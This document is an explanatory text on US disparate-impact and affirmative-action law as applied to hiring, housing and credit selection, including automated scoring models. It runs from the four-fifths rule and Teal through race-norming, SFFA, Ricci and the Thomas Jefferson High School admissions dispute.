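| Applicants (A, B) | Selection rates (A, B) | Impact ratio | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 600, 400 | 40%, 20% | 0.50 | 6.6 |
| 15, 10 | 40%, 20% | 0.50 | 1.1 |
| 6,000, 4,000 | 40%, 36% | 0.90 | 4.0 |

An employer that hires six of 15 applicants from group A and two of 10 from group B fails the four-fifths rule, because group B's hiring rate (20%) is only half of group A's (40%). Yet two more hires from group B would make the rates equal, and luck could easily account for that difference. With 10,000 applicants, hiring rates of 40% and 36% would pass the rule comfortably, even though a gap of four percentage points is then very unlikely to be luck.

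Under the Guidelines, a difference in selection rates smaller than a fifth may still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". A larger difference may not count if the numbers are small and the result is not statistically significant. In that case, the agencies may look at a longer period or at the same procedure in use elsewhere. They may also disregard a large difference if a recruitment drive has brought in an unusual pool of applicants. If an employer has not kept records and the group is underrepresented in the job, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records.

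The ratio can also obscure a large difference in rejection rates when most people pass. If a screening model passes 98% of one group and 90% of another, the impact ratio is 0.92, but members of the second group are five times as likely to be rejected.

The result also depends on who is counted. Under *Wards Cove*, courts should look at qualified people. In the invented example, 300 members of group A and 120 members of group B would do the job well, and the employer selected 180 (60%) and 60 (50%) of them, respectively. The impact ratio among these applicants is 0.83, and the gap falls to 1.9 standard errors, so neither measure would raise much suspicion. No court could make this calculation, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed. In practice, "qualified" tends to mean that a person meets a visible requirement, such as holding a licence. When a plaintiff challenges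 that requirement, using it to define the pool would hide the people it excluded.

### A balanced final result is not a defence

An employer might accept that one stage of its selection process excludes a group and make up for it at the next. The leading case on this approach is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Winnie Teal and three other Black employees of a Connecticut state agency had worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years. They first had to pass a written examination to keep those posts, and all four failed.

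| | Black candidates | White candidates | Ratio of rates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Took the examination | 48 | 259 | |
| Passed | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted | 11 (22.9%) | 35 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

The agency had set the pass mark at 65, apparently to reduce the disparity, but the Black pass rate was still less than four fifths of the white rate. About a month before trial, the state promoted 42% of the Black candidates who had passed and 17% of the white ones, using what the appeals court called an affirmative-action programme, a label the state disputed. The state then argued that Black candidates had done better overall, so nobody could claim disparate impact.

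The Court rejected the argument by five votes to four. Justice Brennan relied on the wording of Title VII, which forbids practices that tend to deprive "any individual" of employment opportunities. The four employees never reached the stage at which the state favoured Black candidates, and other people's promotions did not help them. The state had violated their rights unless it could show that the examination was job related.

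Justice Powell argued in dissent that the majority had confused two kinds of claim. A disparate-treatment claim concerns how the employer treated the individual, but a plaintiff proves disparate impact with group figures, so Powell thought the employer should be able to answer with group figures for the whole process. He was right that a disparate-impact claim cannot exist without a group disparity. But his approach would have let an employer keep a useless test indefinitely, as long as it promoted enough of the Black candidates who passed.

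The enforcement policy in the Guidelines is closer to Powell's view. If the whole process shows no adverse impact, the agencies will usually not pursue its components, but under *Teal* a rejected candidate can still sue. The ruling matters for automated hiring because employers often use a model as the first filter. Equal hiring rates at the end will not excuse a filter that wrongly removes one group's applicants before a person has seen them. The reasoning applies less easily when an interviewer weighs the model's score with other factors, because a low score then does not exclude anyone by itself.

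### Job relatedness and business necessity

Once the plaintiff has proved that a practice causes a disparity, the employer must demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Congress did not define these words, and the decisions it referred to vary in strictness. One passage of *Griggs* uses the standard of a "manifest relationship" to the job, while another uses "business necessity". In *Wards Cove*, the majority had asked only whether a practice served legitimate goals in a significant way, and warned that almost no employer could prove a practice indispensable.

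Courts have since disagreed about how strictly to read the 1991 wording. The Third Circuit read it strictly in *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999), where a Philadelphia transit authority required applicants for its police force to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. The authority had to show that this cutoff measured the minimum fitness needed to do the job successfully, and arguing that fitter officers are better officers was not enough. It later met that standard. Under this approach, an employer using a hiring model would have to justify its threshold as well as the scores.

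Employers usually defend a test by validating it, which means gathering evidence that it measures something relevant to the work. The EEOC Guidelines recognise three kinds of validation study.

Criterion-related validation uses data to show that scores predict, or significantly correlate with, important elements of job performance. A warehouse might test 200 current staff and check whether high scorers make fewer packing errors.

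Content validation shows that a test is a representative sample of important parts of the job. A typing test for typists is a simple example. This method does not suit tests of general traits such as intelligence or personality, because those tests do not sample the work itself.

Construct validation is for tests of an underlying characteristic, such as a test of spatial reasoning for crane operators. The employer has to show that the test measures the characteristic and that the characteristic is important for success in the job.

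Criterion-related validation is the obvious choice for a learned model, because the developer has already trained the model to predict some recorded outcome. But if the record consists of biased ratings, a strong correlation shows only that the model predicts those ratings well. The record also covers only the people the employer hired, so a validation study cannot check directly whether the rejected applicants would have done worse. It is harder still to say whether accurate prediction is a sufficient defence when nobody can explain the model.

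An employer also needs evidence to support the way it uses a score. Evidence that justifies a pass mark may not justify ranking applicants if ranking excludes more members of a group. Cutoffs should normally reflect what the employer expects of competent staff. Employers cannot rely on a test's reputation or a vendor's promotional material in place of evidence. That rule dates from the era of paper tests, but it applies equally to a company that buys a scoring system and has only the vendor's claims about it.

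### The less discriminatory alternative

An employer that proves business necessity can still lose if the plaintiff then demonstrates that another practice was available and that the employer refuses to adopt it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court described this alternative as a practice that has less disparate impact and serves the employer's legitimate needs. For instance, a shorter test of two relevant skills might predict performance as well as a long general examination and exclude fewer Black applicants.

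The law is unsettled on how good the alternative has to be. Section 703(k) refers to the law as it existed on June 4, 1989. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse dates *Wards Cove* to the next day, so Congress plainly meant to exclude that decision, including its requirement that the alternative be equally effective after accounting for costs and other burdens. But Justice White's opinion in *Wards Cove* took the point about costs from Justice O'Connor's opinion in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), so an employer can argue that it was already part of the law on June 4. A plaintiff can answer that O'Connor wrote that passage for only four justices and that it was never binding.

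The Guidelines are stricter with employers on this point than the statute is. When a procedure has an adverse impact and needs a validity study, the employer should look for suitable alternatives as part of the study. If two procedures are "substantially equally valid", it should use the one with the smaller impact. Under section 703(k), an employer is not liable merely because it never looked for an alternative, and the plaintiff has to find one. Finding one used to require a rival test and evidence that it worked. With a learned model, either side may be able to search for an alternative by computer, provided it has the data.

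### What Inclusive Communities added for housing

In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. The Act has no equivalent of section 703(k), so the Court also had to decide the limits of those claims. The Texas agency distributed federal tax credits to developers of low-income housing. A Dallas non-profit that helps poorer families find homes in the suburbs claimed that the agency approved too many projects in Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. Between 1999 and 2008, the agency approved credits for 49.7% of the proposed units for non-elderly tenants in areas where fewer than 10% of residents were white, but only 37.4% in areas where at least 90% were white.

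Justice Kennedy, writing for a five-to-four majority, placed safeguards on such claims, partly out of the same concern about quotas that Justice White had raised in *Wards Cove*. A plaintiff must meet a "robust causality requirement" by pointing to a policy that causes the disparity, which protects defendants from liability for "racial disparities they did not create". Kennedy doubted that the non-profit could meet this requirement, because developers weigh many factors when deciding where to build and federal law limits how a state agency can award the credits.

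Defendants must also be allowed to explain the valid interests behind their policies, which Kennedy compared to the business necessity defence in employment. A housing authority might reasonably choose to renew a decaying inner-city neighbourhood or to build in a wealthier suburb, and the Act does not require either. Planners can consider cost, traffic and the preservation of historic buildings. Kennedy wrote, quoting *Griggs*, that the law requires the removal of "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers" but leaves valid policies in place. A court that finds a violation should concentrate on ending the practice by race-neutral means. In 2016 the trial judge ruled for Texas because the non-profit had not identified a specific policy that caused the disparity.

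Cases about tenant-screening software could depend on how strictly courts read the causality requirement. Suppose a landlord rejects applicants with low credit scores, and Black applicants in the area have lower scores on average because of past discrimination by lenders. The landlord could argue that it did not create the disparity. But Duke Power had not created North Carolina's segregated schools either, and the Supreme Court still held it responsible for turning their effects into a barrier to employment. On that view, the landlord's cutoff causes the exclusion, and the court should decide whether credit scores predict unpaid rent well enough to justify the cutoff.

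## What the law forbids in quotas, preferences and adjusted scores

An employer that fears a disparate-impact suit could even out its selection rates by reserving places for a group, favouring its members or adjusting their test scores. Most of these measures are unlawful, or lawful only under narrow conditions, which differ for public bodies, private employers and lenders.

### Preferences to cure an imbalance

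In 1964, opponents of the civil rights bill argued that it would force employers to hire by racial quota. According to *Affirmative Action*, a legal text, supporters kept the bill away from a committee where powerful southern senators could have killed it, and agreed to amendments so that they could get the two-thirds majority needed to end debate. That compromise produced Section 703(j), which provides that nothing in Title VII "shall be interpreted to require" preferential treatment because a group's share of an employer's workforce differs from its share of the local population or labour force.

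Title VII does not require an employer whose staff is 5% Black in a city that is 30% Black to favour Black applicants until the figures match. It also does not require the employer to equalise its hiring model's selection rates across groups, although the employer may have to justify the model if the rates differ.

Section 703(j) does not forbid preferences or stop courts from ordering them against employers and unions that have discriminated. In *Sheet Metal Workers v. EEOC* (1986), the Supreme Court upheld an order setting a goal of about 29% nonwhite membership for a New York union that had excluded nonwhite workers for years and defied earlier court orders.

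### Adjusted test scores

Under Section 703(l), an employer selecting or referring people for jobs or promotions may not adjust the scores of "employment related tests", use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress added the section in 1991 to end a practice called race-norming.

In the 1980s, state employment offices used the General Aptitude Test Battery, a federal test of abilities such as reasoning and finger dexterity, to decide which job seekers to refer to employers. Black and Hispanic job seekers scored lower on average, so ranking by raw score would have left many of them without referrals. The Labor Department encouraged the offices to convert each score into a percentile within the person's own group (Black, Hispanic or "other").

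Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the average is 80 in group A and 70 in group B:

applicant from A with 82 points: (82 − 80) / 10 = 0.2 standard deviations above average, or the 58th percentile

applicant from B with 74 points: (74 − 70) / 10 = 0.4 standard deviations above average, or the 66th percentile

The office would rank the applicant from group B higher, despite a raw score eight points lower.

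The Justice Department objected in 1986 that this was racial discrimination. A scientific panel reviewed the practice for the Labor Department and in 1989 recommended continuing to adjust scores. The test predicted job performance only modestly, with a correlation of about 0.3, and the groups differed more in their test scores than in their job performance. Ranking by raw score would therefore have rejected a larger share of capable Black and Hispanic workers than of capable white workers. The model in the hiring example has the same problem, since it selects a smaller share of capable applicants in group B than in group A. Computer scientists later turned this concern into a formal definition of fairness, after Congress had outlawed the score adjustments meant to address it.

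In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) compare race-norming with a well-known proposal in fair machine learning, which sets a different cutoff for each group so that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. They write that the 1991 Act outlawed this kind of adjustment in employment.

Employers can still change how they score everyone. They can drop a bad question, weight the sections differently or treat close scores as equal (banding). A federal appeals court approved banding in *Chicago Firefighters Local 2 v. City of Chicago* (2001), where Judge Posner compared it to giving letter grades. He added that banding would be forbidden race-norming if an employer adopted it to make Black candidates' lower scores look higher.

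Courts have also allowed some fitness tests to use different cutoffs for men and women. The FBI required male trainees to do 30 push-ups and female trainees 14. Jay Bauer, who did 29, sued under Title VII, including section 703(l). In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), another appeals court held that an employer may set different numbers for each sex if the numbers represent the same level of fitness. The court relied on physiological differences between men and women, so its argument would not easily extend to race or to a test of reasoning. That would make it harder for an employer to use the case to argue that 74 points in group B show the same ability as 82 in group A.

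### Public bodies and universities

The Constitution restricts the government's use of racial preferences even when no test is involved. Courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and narrowly tailored means. Title VI holds private universities that accept federal funds to the same standard.

*Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978) concerned the medical school at Davis, which had set aside 16 of its 100 places for disadvantaged minority applicants. Allan Bakke, a white man whom the school rejected twice, could compete for only 84. Four justices thought the programme violated Title VI and four would have upheld it, so Justice Powell's opinion was decisive. He rejected the reserved places because they excluded applicants from part of the class because of their race. But he accepted that a university could seek a diverse student body, and could treat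 race as a "plus" in an applicant's file if everyone competed for every place.

In *City of Richmond v. J.A. Croson Co.* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a programme that required the main contractors on Richmond, Virginia's public construction projects to pass at least 30% of the value of each contract to minority-owned businesses. The city's population was half Black, but minority-owned businesses had won only 0.67% of its main construction contracts over five years. The Court ruled that the city had not identified discrimination in its own construction industry. The city should have compared the share of contracts that minority-owned businesses won with the number of qualified minority contractors, which it did not know. Richmond had also not considered race-neutral help for small firms, and its plan covered Aleut-owned businesses although the city may never have had an Aleut resident.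 The Court left room for a city to use racial preferences, in an extreme case, to undo discrimination that it could document.

In 2003, the Supreme Court reached different results on two University of Michigan admissions policies because they took race into account differently. The undergraduate college gave applicants from underrepresented minorities 20 points on a 150-point scale, where 100 points guaranteed admission. In *Gratz v. Bollinger*, the Court held that this automatic bonus was not narrowly tailored, since it decided the outcome for almost every minimally qualified minority applicant. The law school considered race while reading each file, without assigning points. The Court upheld that system in *Grutter v. Bollinger* and said it expected such preferences to be unnecessary in 25 years.

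They lasted 20. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, neither of which used a fixed quota. Chief Justice Roberts gave several reasons:

- The universities' aims, such as training future leaders, were too vague for a court to tell whether they had been met.
- Their racial categories were crude. "Asian", for instance, put South Asian and East Asian applicants together.
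- Places were limited, so an advantage for some applicants was a disadvantage for others.
- The universities assumed that students of one race would share a point of view.
- The programmes had no end date.

Applicants may still write about how race has affected their lives, but a university must judge them on what they did or learned as individuals. *Grutter* is no longer a safe basis for using race as a plus factor.

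Three years earlier, Ho and Xiang had doubted that *Grutter* could protect a model that uses race. The college in *Gratz* lost even though it also considered grades, test scores, essays and leadership, so it may not help a developer that race is only one of hundreds of features. Ho and Xiang thought the contracting cases offered a better defence. A public body could measure how much of a disparity its own discrimination had caused and adjust its model by that amount. This argument still has some support after 2023, because the Court named remedying specific, identified instances of unlawful discrimination as a compelling interest. But it is hard to use in practice, since the body has to produce evidence of its own past discrimination and then separate its effects from those of poverty, schooling and other people's prejudice.

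*Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues for reading the 2023 decision narrowly, so that public and private bodies could correct systems that are neutral only in form. That reading is difficult to defend when the correction itself depends on a person's race, because the Court insists that equal protection applies to everyone in the same way.

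Public bodies have slightly more freedom to classify people by sex than by race, because the classification need only be substantially related to an important government aim. Even accurate statistics may not be enough to justify it. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), Oklahoma set a higher minimum age for men than for women to buy weak beer. According to the state's figures, police had arrested 2% of young men and 0.18% of young women for drunk driving. The Court found this too weak a basis for treating all young men differently.

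### Voluntary plans by private employers

The Supreme Court has read Title VII as allowing private employers some preferences. *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) concerned an aluminium plant in Louisiana where Black people held less than 2% of the skilled craft jobs but made up 39% of the local workforce. The company and the union set up a training programme and reserved half of the places for Black employees until the two shares matched. Brian Weber, a white worker, sued after the programme admitted Black colleagues with less seniority instead of him.

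In United Steelworkers v. Weber (1979), a white worker challenged a training programme that reserved half its places for Black workers. Read literally, Title VII seemed to support him, because it forbids racial discrimination in admission to training programmes. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him, relying on the history and purpose of the statute, which Congress had passed to open jobs to Black workers. It also relied on section 703(j), which says that Title VII does not "require" preferences. The Court reasoned that Congress could have added "or permit" if it had wanted to ban voluntary ones.

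*Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987) extended this to sex. None of the 238 skilled craft workers at a California county agency was a woman. The agency promoted Diane Joyce to road dispatcher over Paul Johnson, who had scored 75 to her 73 in an interview. It had reserved no jobs for women and counted sex as one factor among several. The Court upheld the promotion under Title VII; Johnson had not raised a constitutional claim.

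Under these two decisions, an employer's plan must respond to a manifest imbalance in traditionally segregated jobs, so simply valuing diversity is not enough. For skilled jobs, the employer must compare its staff with the people who have the required skills. The plan may not unnecessarily harm other employees, for instance by dismissing them or barring them from advancement. It must also be temporary and aim to reach a balanced workforce rather than maintain one.

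Lawyers disagree about whether *Weber* and *Johnson* are still good law. Those who think they are argue that *Students for Fair Admissions* interpreted the Constitution and Title VI, and did not overrule either decision. Only the Supreme Court can overrule its own precedents, and it is usually more reluctant to overrule those that interpret a statute, because Congress can correct a mistake. Congress rewrote much of Title VII in 1991 without overturning either decision, and provided that the amendments did not affect lawful affirmative action.

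Opponents reply that the Court now reads statutes much more literally than it did in 1979. In *Ames*, all nine justices refused to give members of majority groups less protection. Justice Gorsuch wrote in *Students for Fair Admissions* that Titles VI and VII use essentially the same terms. Congress also added the motivating-factor rule in section 703(m) after *Johnson*. Since *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), a worker challenging a job transfer has to show only some harm, which may also make it easier for employees to challenge exclusion from a mentoring or training scheme.

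Lower courts must follow *Weber* and *Johnson* for now, but the current Supreme Court could well overrule or narrow them. Even if they stand, they may not protect many programmes. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that a venture capital fund's contest, which awarded $20,000 grants to businesses owned by Black women, probably violated section 1981, an 1866 law that bans racial discrimination in contracts. The court also ruled that the contest could not qualify as a valid remedial plan because it completely excluded owners of other races.

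### Reserved shares, goals, plus factors and tie-breaks

People often call any numerical or racial preference a quota, but the law distinguishes between several practices.

| Practice | Example | Public or federally funded body | Private employer under Title VII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved share | 16 of 100 places are open only to one group | Unlawful, except perhaps as a remedy for proven discrimination | Upheld in *Weber*; now very risky |
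| Numerical goal | The employer hopes that 30% of its engineers will be women | Lawful if it guides recruitment; unlawful if officials select people by race to reach it | Lawful if it guides recruitment; preferences used to reach it must satisfy *Weber* and *Johnson* |
| Plus factor | Membership of a group improves an application | Unlawful for race in admissions since 2023 | Upheld for sex in *Johnson*; otherwise a motivating factor |
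| Tie-break | Group membership decides between equal candidates | Struck down for race in school assignment in 2007 | Unlawful unless the plan satisfies *Weber* and *Johnson* |

Numerical goals are the least risky of these because an employer can pursue them without treating any candidate differently, for example by advertising more widely. For decades, Executive Order 11246 required federal contractors to set such goals. Under the regulations, these goals were not quotas. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A goal becomes legally risky when it affects individual decisions. If a company pays managers a bonus for reaching 30% women, a rejected man can use the bonus as evidence that his sex counted against him.

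Courts treat tie-breaks by race or sex as decisions based on race or sex because the attribute determines who wins. In *Parents Involved in Community Schools v. Seattle School District No. 1* (2007), as Ho and Xiang describe it, Seattle used race to choose among students for oversubscribed schools whose racial balance differed from the district's by more than 10 percentage points. The tie-break could favour white or nonwhite students, depending on the school, but the Supreme Court struck it down. In a 1996 employment case, a New Jersey school board had to dismiss one of two teachers who had started on the same day and whom it considered equally qualified. It kept the Black teacher to preserve diversity. A federal appeals court held that this violated Title VII because the board was not remedying discrimination or an imbalance and because the white teacher had lost her job.

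A learned model rarely produces exact ties. If two applicants score 0.731 and 0.729, an employer can treat them as equal only by deciding that a difference that small doesn't matter. The employer may have good statistical grounds for that decision, but if it then chooses between them by race, it needs a separate legal justification.

### Special purpose credit programmes

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has an exception with no direct equivalent in Title VII. It lets lenders offer special purpose credit programmes to a defined class of people whose needs the ordinary market does not meet. The exception covers programmes authorised by law for economically disadvantaged people, certain programmes run by non-profits, and for-profit programmes that "meet special social needs" under standards the regulator sets. Under the old rules, a bank could have offered Black first-time buyers a mortgage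 with a smaller deposit if it had a written plan and the buyers would probably have been refused credit, or offered worse terms, under its usual standards.

The CFPB's 2026 rule, which also removed the effects test, bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. They may still use religion, marital status, age or receipt of public assistance, but must provide evidence that each borrower would otherwise have been refused credit because of that characteristic, whereas evidence that the borrower would have received worse terms used to be enough.

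The Bureau reasons that a programme may discriminate by a trait only where this is necessary to overcome a denial of credit based on the same trait. Since the Act already forbids lenders to refuse people because of race or sex, the Bureau sees no need for programmes based on those traits. Consumer advocates objected that Congress knew about the ban on discrimination when it created the exception. They also pointed out that a lender could meet the new evidence requirement only by admitting that it would otherwise break the law. Their objection has force where the Act forbids the refusal in question, because no law-abiding lender could then meet the requirement, and the rule would in effect ban the programme.

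Seven federal agencies also rescinded a 2022 statement to lenders that had encouraged these programmes, according to the Federal Register's *Interagency Rescission of the Interagency Statement on Special Purpose Credit Programs* (2026). They cited *Students for Fair Admissions* as establishing that a general wish to remedy societal discrimination cannot justify race-based policies. The Federal Reserve withdrew the guidance separately, according to Cooley's *Federal Agencies Rescind Interagency Statement on Special Purpose Credit Programs*. Mortgage lenders face a further problem because the Fair Housing Act also applies to them, and in September 2025 HUD withdrew its guidance on how that Act treats such programmes.

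Some banks had already closed their programmes (Place, *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban*, 2026). The community bankers' association ICBA had opposed the change, arguing that programmes unable to consider race or sex would do less to widen access to credit (ICBA, *Agencies rescind SPCP statement*, 2026). One of the lawsuits against the rule, filed on October 29 by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers, also challenges these limits (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

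For-profit lenders can still design programmes around income or neighbourhood. The CFPB confirms that these programmes do not need the exception if people of every race and sex can apply and the criteria are not a proxy or pretext. Changing a credit score is riskier. The Bureau's official commentary allows a statistically sound scoring system to use only one protected attribute, age, and the system must not count old age against an applicant.

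### Is a model's score an "employment related test"?

Section 703(l) plainly covers a written aptitude test. It is less clear whether it covers a score that a model computes from a résumé, because Title VII does not define "employment related tests".

An applicant challenging group-specific cutoffs would argue that the model's score functions as a test result, because it ranks candidates and the employer rejects those below a certain number. The statute's wording supports this argument, since Congress used a broader phrase in the ban than the "professionally developed ability test" of section 703(h). An employer that defends its model with a validation study would also find it awkward to deny that the model is a test.

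The employer could answer that, in ordinary English, a test is a task that people perform, such as answering questions or typing a letter. A résumé model only evaluates existing records. Congress was responding to the rescoring of an aptitude test, and it used the wider term "employment practice" elsewhere in the same section to cover every method of selection.

Whether a hiring tool counts as a test may depend on the product. An online game that measures memory, or a recorded interview that software scores, fits the ordinary meaning of "test" much better than a program that ranks résumés. Many systems combine the two by feeding a test result into a larger model. If the model weights that result differently for women and men, a court could find that the employer altered a test result, whatever the employer calls the final score.

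Even if a court accepts that an employer's model is not a "test", the employer has still treated people differently by race or sex and needs a defence under the rest of Title VII. Jason Bent's *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), cited by Ho and Xiang, concludes that the most plausible defence is a voluntary affirmative-action plan. The meaning of "test" therefore matters mainly to employers whose plans meet the conditions in *Weber* and *Johnson*, and only as long as those decisions stand.

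## What an employer may do about a disparity before and after the results are known

An employer that dislikes the racial pattern in its test results might throw the test out, or keep the results and design a different test for next time. The law treats these two responses differently. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, Connecticut, for discarding two promotion exams after the city learned which firefighters had passed. The same opinion allows employers to design a test, before anyone takes it, so that every group has a fair chance.

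### The New Haven exams

In late 2003, 118 New Haven firefighters took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the city paid a consulting firm $100,000 to write the exams. To learn what the jobs required, the firm's staff interviewed officers, rode with them on duty and sent questionnaires to most officers in the department. They deliberately oversampled minority firefighters so that the exams would not unintentionally favour white candidates. Candidates received a list of the chapters the written questions came from and had three months to study. In the oral exam, they explained how they would handle hypothetical situations, and a panel of three senior officers from other states scored their answers. Under the union contract, the written exam counted for 60% of the total score and the oral exam for 40%.

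| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lieutenant: completed the exam | 43 | 19 | 15 |
| Lieutenant: passed | 25 (58.1%) | 6 (31.6%) | 3 (20%) |
| Lieutenant: eligible for immediate promotion | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Captain: completed the exam | 25 | 8 | 8 |
| Captain: passed | 16 (64%) | 3 (37.5%) | 3 (37.5%) |
| Captain: eligible for immediate promotion | 7 | 0 | 2 |

The Black pass rate was 54% of the white rate on the lieutenant exam and 59% on the captain exam, far below four fifths. The city had eight vacancies for lieutenant and seven for captain, and its charter required it to fill each one from the three highest remaining scorers. No Black candidate scored high enough to be considered for any of these vacancies.

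A civil service board had to certify the results before the city could promote anyone, and firefighters on both sides threatened to sue over the decision. Frank Ricci, who is dyslexic, told the board that he had spent more than $1,000 on the study materials and on paying a neighbour to read them onto tape, and had studied for 8 to 13 hours a day. The city's lawyer argued that promotions based on the exams would break federal law. Christopher Hornick, a psychologist who ran a competing test company, told the board that another method would probably have had less adverse impact. But he also called the exams reasonably good, and suggested certifying the results and changing the process in future. The board split two to two, so the results were not certified. Eighteen firefighters who had passed, seventeen white and one Hispanic, sued the city.

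The lower courts ruled for New Haven. They reasoned that wanting to avoid a disparate impact was not discriminatory intent, and that the city had treated everyone alike because it promoted nobody.

### Strong basis in evidence

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Justice Kennedy's opinion began by finding that New Haven had rejected the results because the higher-scoring candidates were white, so its decision was based on race, however good its ultimate aim. The city therefore needed a defence, and the only one it offered was that certifying the results would have exposed it to disparate-impact liability.

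The two sides disagreed about how sure an employer must be of that. The firefighters argued that avoiding disparate impact could never justify a race-based decision, or could justify one only if the employer was actually breaking the law. Kennedy thought the first position ignored half of what Congress had enacted, and the second would discourage employers from correcting their own practices, because they rarely know for certain that a practice is unlawful. The city argued that an honest belief was enough. Kennedy answered that employers would then discard lawful exams at the slightest hint of a disparity, which would amount to "a de facto quota system".

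The Court adopted a standard between these positions, borrowed from constitutional cases such as *Croson*. Before taking race-conscious action to avoid a disparate impact, an employer must have a strong basis in evidence to believe that it will be liable if it does not act.

The Court applied the standard by working through the steps of a disparate-impact claim. The disparity in New Haven's exam results was easily large enough to satisfy the first step, so the outcome depended on whether the exams were job related and whether the city had refused an equally valid alternative with less disparate impact.

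The evidence supported the view that the exams were job related. The consultants had studied the jobs closely, and the one outside witness with firefighting experience considered the questions relevant. The contract provided for a technical report on the exams' validity, but the city never requested it.

The city suggested three alternatives:

- It could have counted the written exam for 30% and the oral for 70%. Two Black candidates would then have been eligible for the lieutenant vacancies and one for the captain vacancies. But the city had no evidence that this weighting would identify good officers equally well.
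- It could have banded the scores by rounding them to whole numbers, which the city said would have made four Black candidates and one Hispanic candidate eligible. The Court held that adopting this method after seeing the results, in order to make minority scores look higher, would have violated section 703(l).
- It could have used an assessment centre, where candidates respond to realistic situations as they would in the field. Hornick had mentioned this only briefly, and Ricci had told the board that the department would need several years to develop one.

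The Court therefore ruled for the firefighters without a trial. The four dissenters would have asked only whether the city had good cause for its decision. Justice Alito replied in a concurrence that even under that test the city should not win without a trial, because a jury could find that its real motive was to please a politically powerful pastor and his supporters.

To justify discarding a test under this standard, an employer has to collect evidence that the test is defective, and the people whom the test excluded could use that evidence against the employer. Keeping the results also carries some legal risk. Kennedy wrote that if New Haven certified the exams and then faced a disparate-impact suit, it could defend itself by pointing to the liability it would have incurred by discarding them. But in 2011 a federal appeals court allowed Michael Briscoe, a Black firefighter, to proceed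 with a suit over the 60/40 weighting.

### Changing the process before anyone is assessed

Kennedy limited the ruling. He wrote that Title VII lets an employer consider, before giving a test, how to design it to "provide a fair opportunity for all individuals, regardless of their race". The Supreme Court also did not question efforts to give all groups a fair chance to apply. It objected to changing the rules after candidates had relied on them. By then, identifiable people had earned a chance of promotion, and the city took it away because of their race.

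Employers can still use process-based inclusion, which widens access by changing how they find and assess people, without setting each group's share of those selected.

Wider recruitment changes who applies. A company that has always hired through its employees' friends might advertise publicly or visit colleges it used to ignore. Its usual applicants face more competition, but it judges everyone by the same standard, and *Ricci* supports efforts of this kind. The legal risk rises if the company offers a preparatory course only to members of a particular group. Wider recruitment may also leave a disparity in selection rates unchanged. In the hiring example from the first section, 200 more applicants from group B with similar records would put about 40 more people above the threshold, but group B's selection rate would still be 20%, half of group A's.

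Dropping a needless requirement changes selection rates. If a warehouse stops requiring packers to have a high school diploma, people without one can compete for the job, and graduates lose an advantage that the work did not justify. *Griggs* may oblige the employer to make this change. The employer may also drop a requirement that it could have defended, since Title VII does not oblige employers to keep every lawful requirement.

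An employer can also redesign a test and validate the new version. New Haven could have investigated whether command skills mattered more than knowledge of the manuals and, if they did, negotiated a 30/70 weighting with the union before the exam. Some candidates would have ranked lower than under the old formula, but nobody would have known which ones. By January 2004 the results were known, and the same change would have moved particular people down the list. Validation also gives the employer the evidence of job relatedness it will need if the new test still has a disparate impact.

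In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewers score the answers against criteria written in advance. New Haven's oral exam worked much like this, with checklists and several hours of training for the assessors. Candidates who would have charmed an interviewer in an unstructured conversation may lose out, but the employer treats everyone alike and has records of its specific reasons if a rejected candidate alleges disparate treatment. New Haven's consultants also put one white, one Black and one Hispanic assessor on each panel. This is a less certain model for other employers, because the U.S. Supreme Court mentioned it without criticism but the case was not about how the city chose its assessors.

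Race-neutral criteria, such as family income or the school someone attended, can change the racial mix of those selected even when the people making the selection don't know anyone's race. When places are limited, each person who gains a place under these criteria displaces someone else. The Supreme Court has often encouraged such criteria as an alternative to racial preferences, including in *Croson* and *Inclusive Communities*. They are the most legally contested of these measures because officials might choose them for their racial effects.

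### Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County

The leading dispute concerns Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology, a highly selective public school in northern Virginia. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, described the history in *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023). Applicants used to pay a $100 fee and take three standardised tests. Those who did well took a further exam and submitted teachers' recommendations. In 2019, 71.5% of the students were Asian American. In 2020 the school offered places to ten or fewer Black students.

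The county school board abolished the fee and the standardised tests that autumn, and in December it adopted a new policy. Each public middle school in the area now receives places equal to 1.5% of its eighth-grade students. The other applicants compete for about 100 remaining places. Evaluators consider grades, an essay, a description of the applicant's skills and four "experience factors", such as eligibility for free school meals or attendance at a middle school that had sent few students in the past. They do not see applicants' names or race.

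| Group | Share of applicants, 2021 | Share of offers, 2021 | Offers relative to applicants |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Asian American | 48.59% | 54.36% | 1.12 |
| White | 23.86% | 22.36% | 0.94 |
| Hispanic | 10.95% | 11.27% | 1.03 |
| Black | 10% | 7.9% | 0.79 |
| Multiracial or other | 6.6% | 4.91% | 0.74 |

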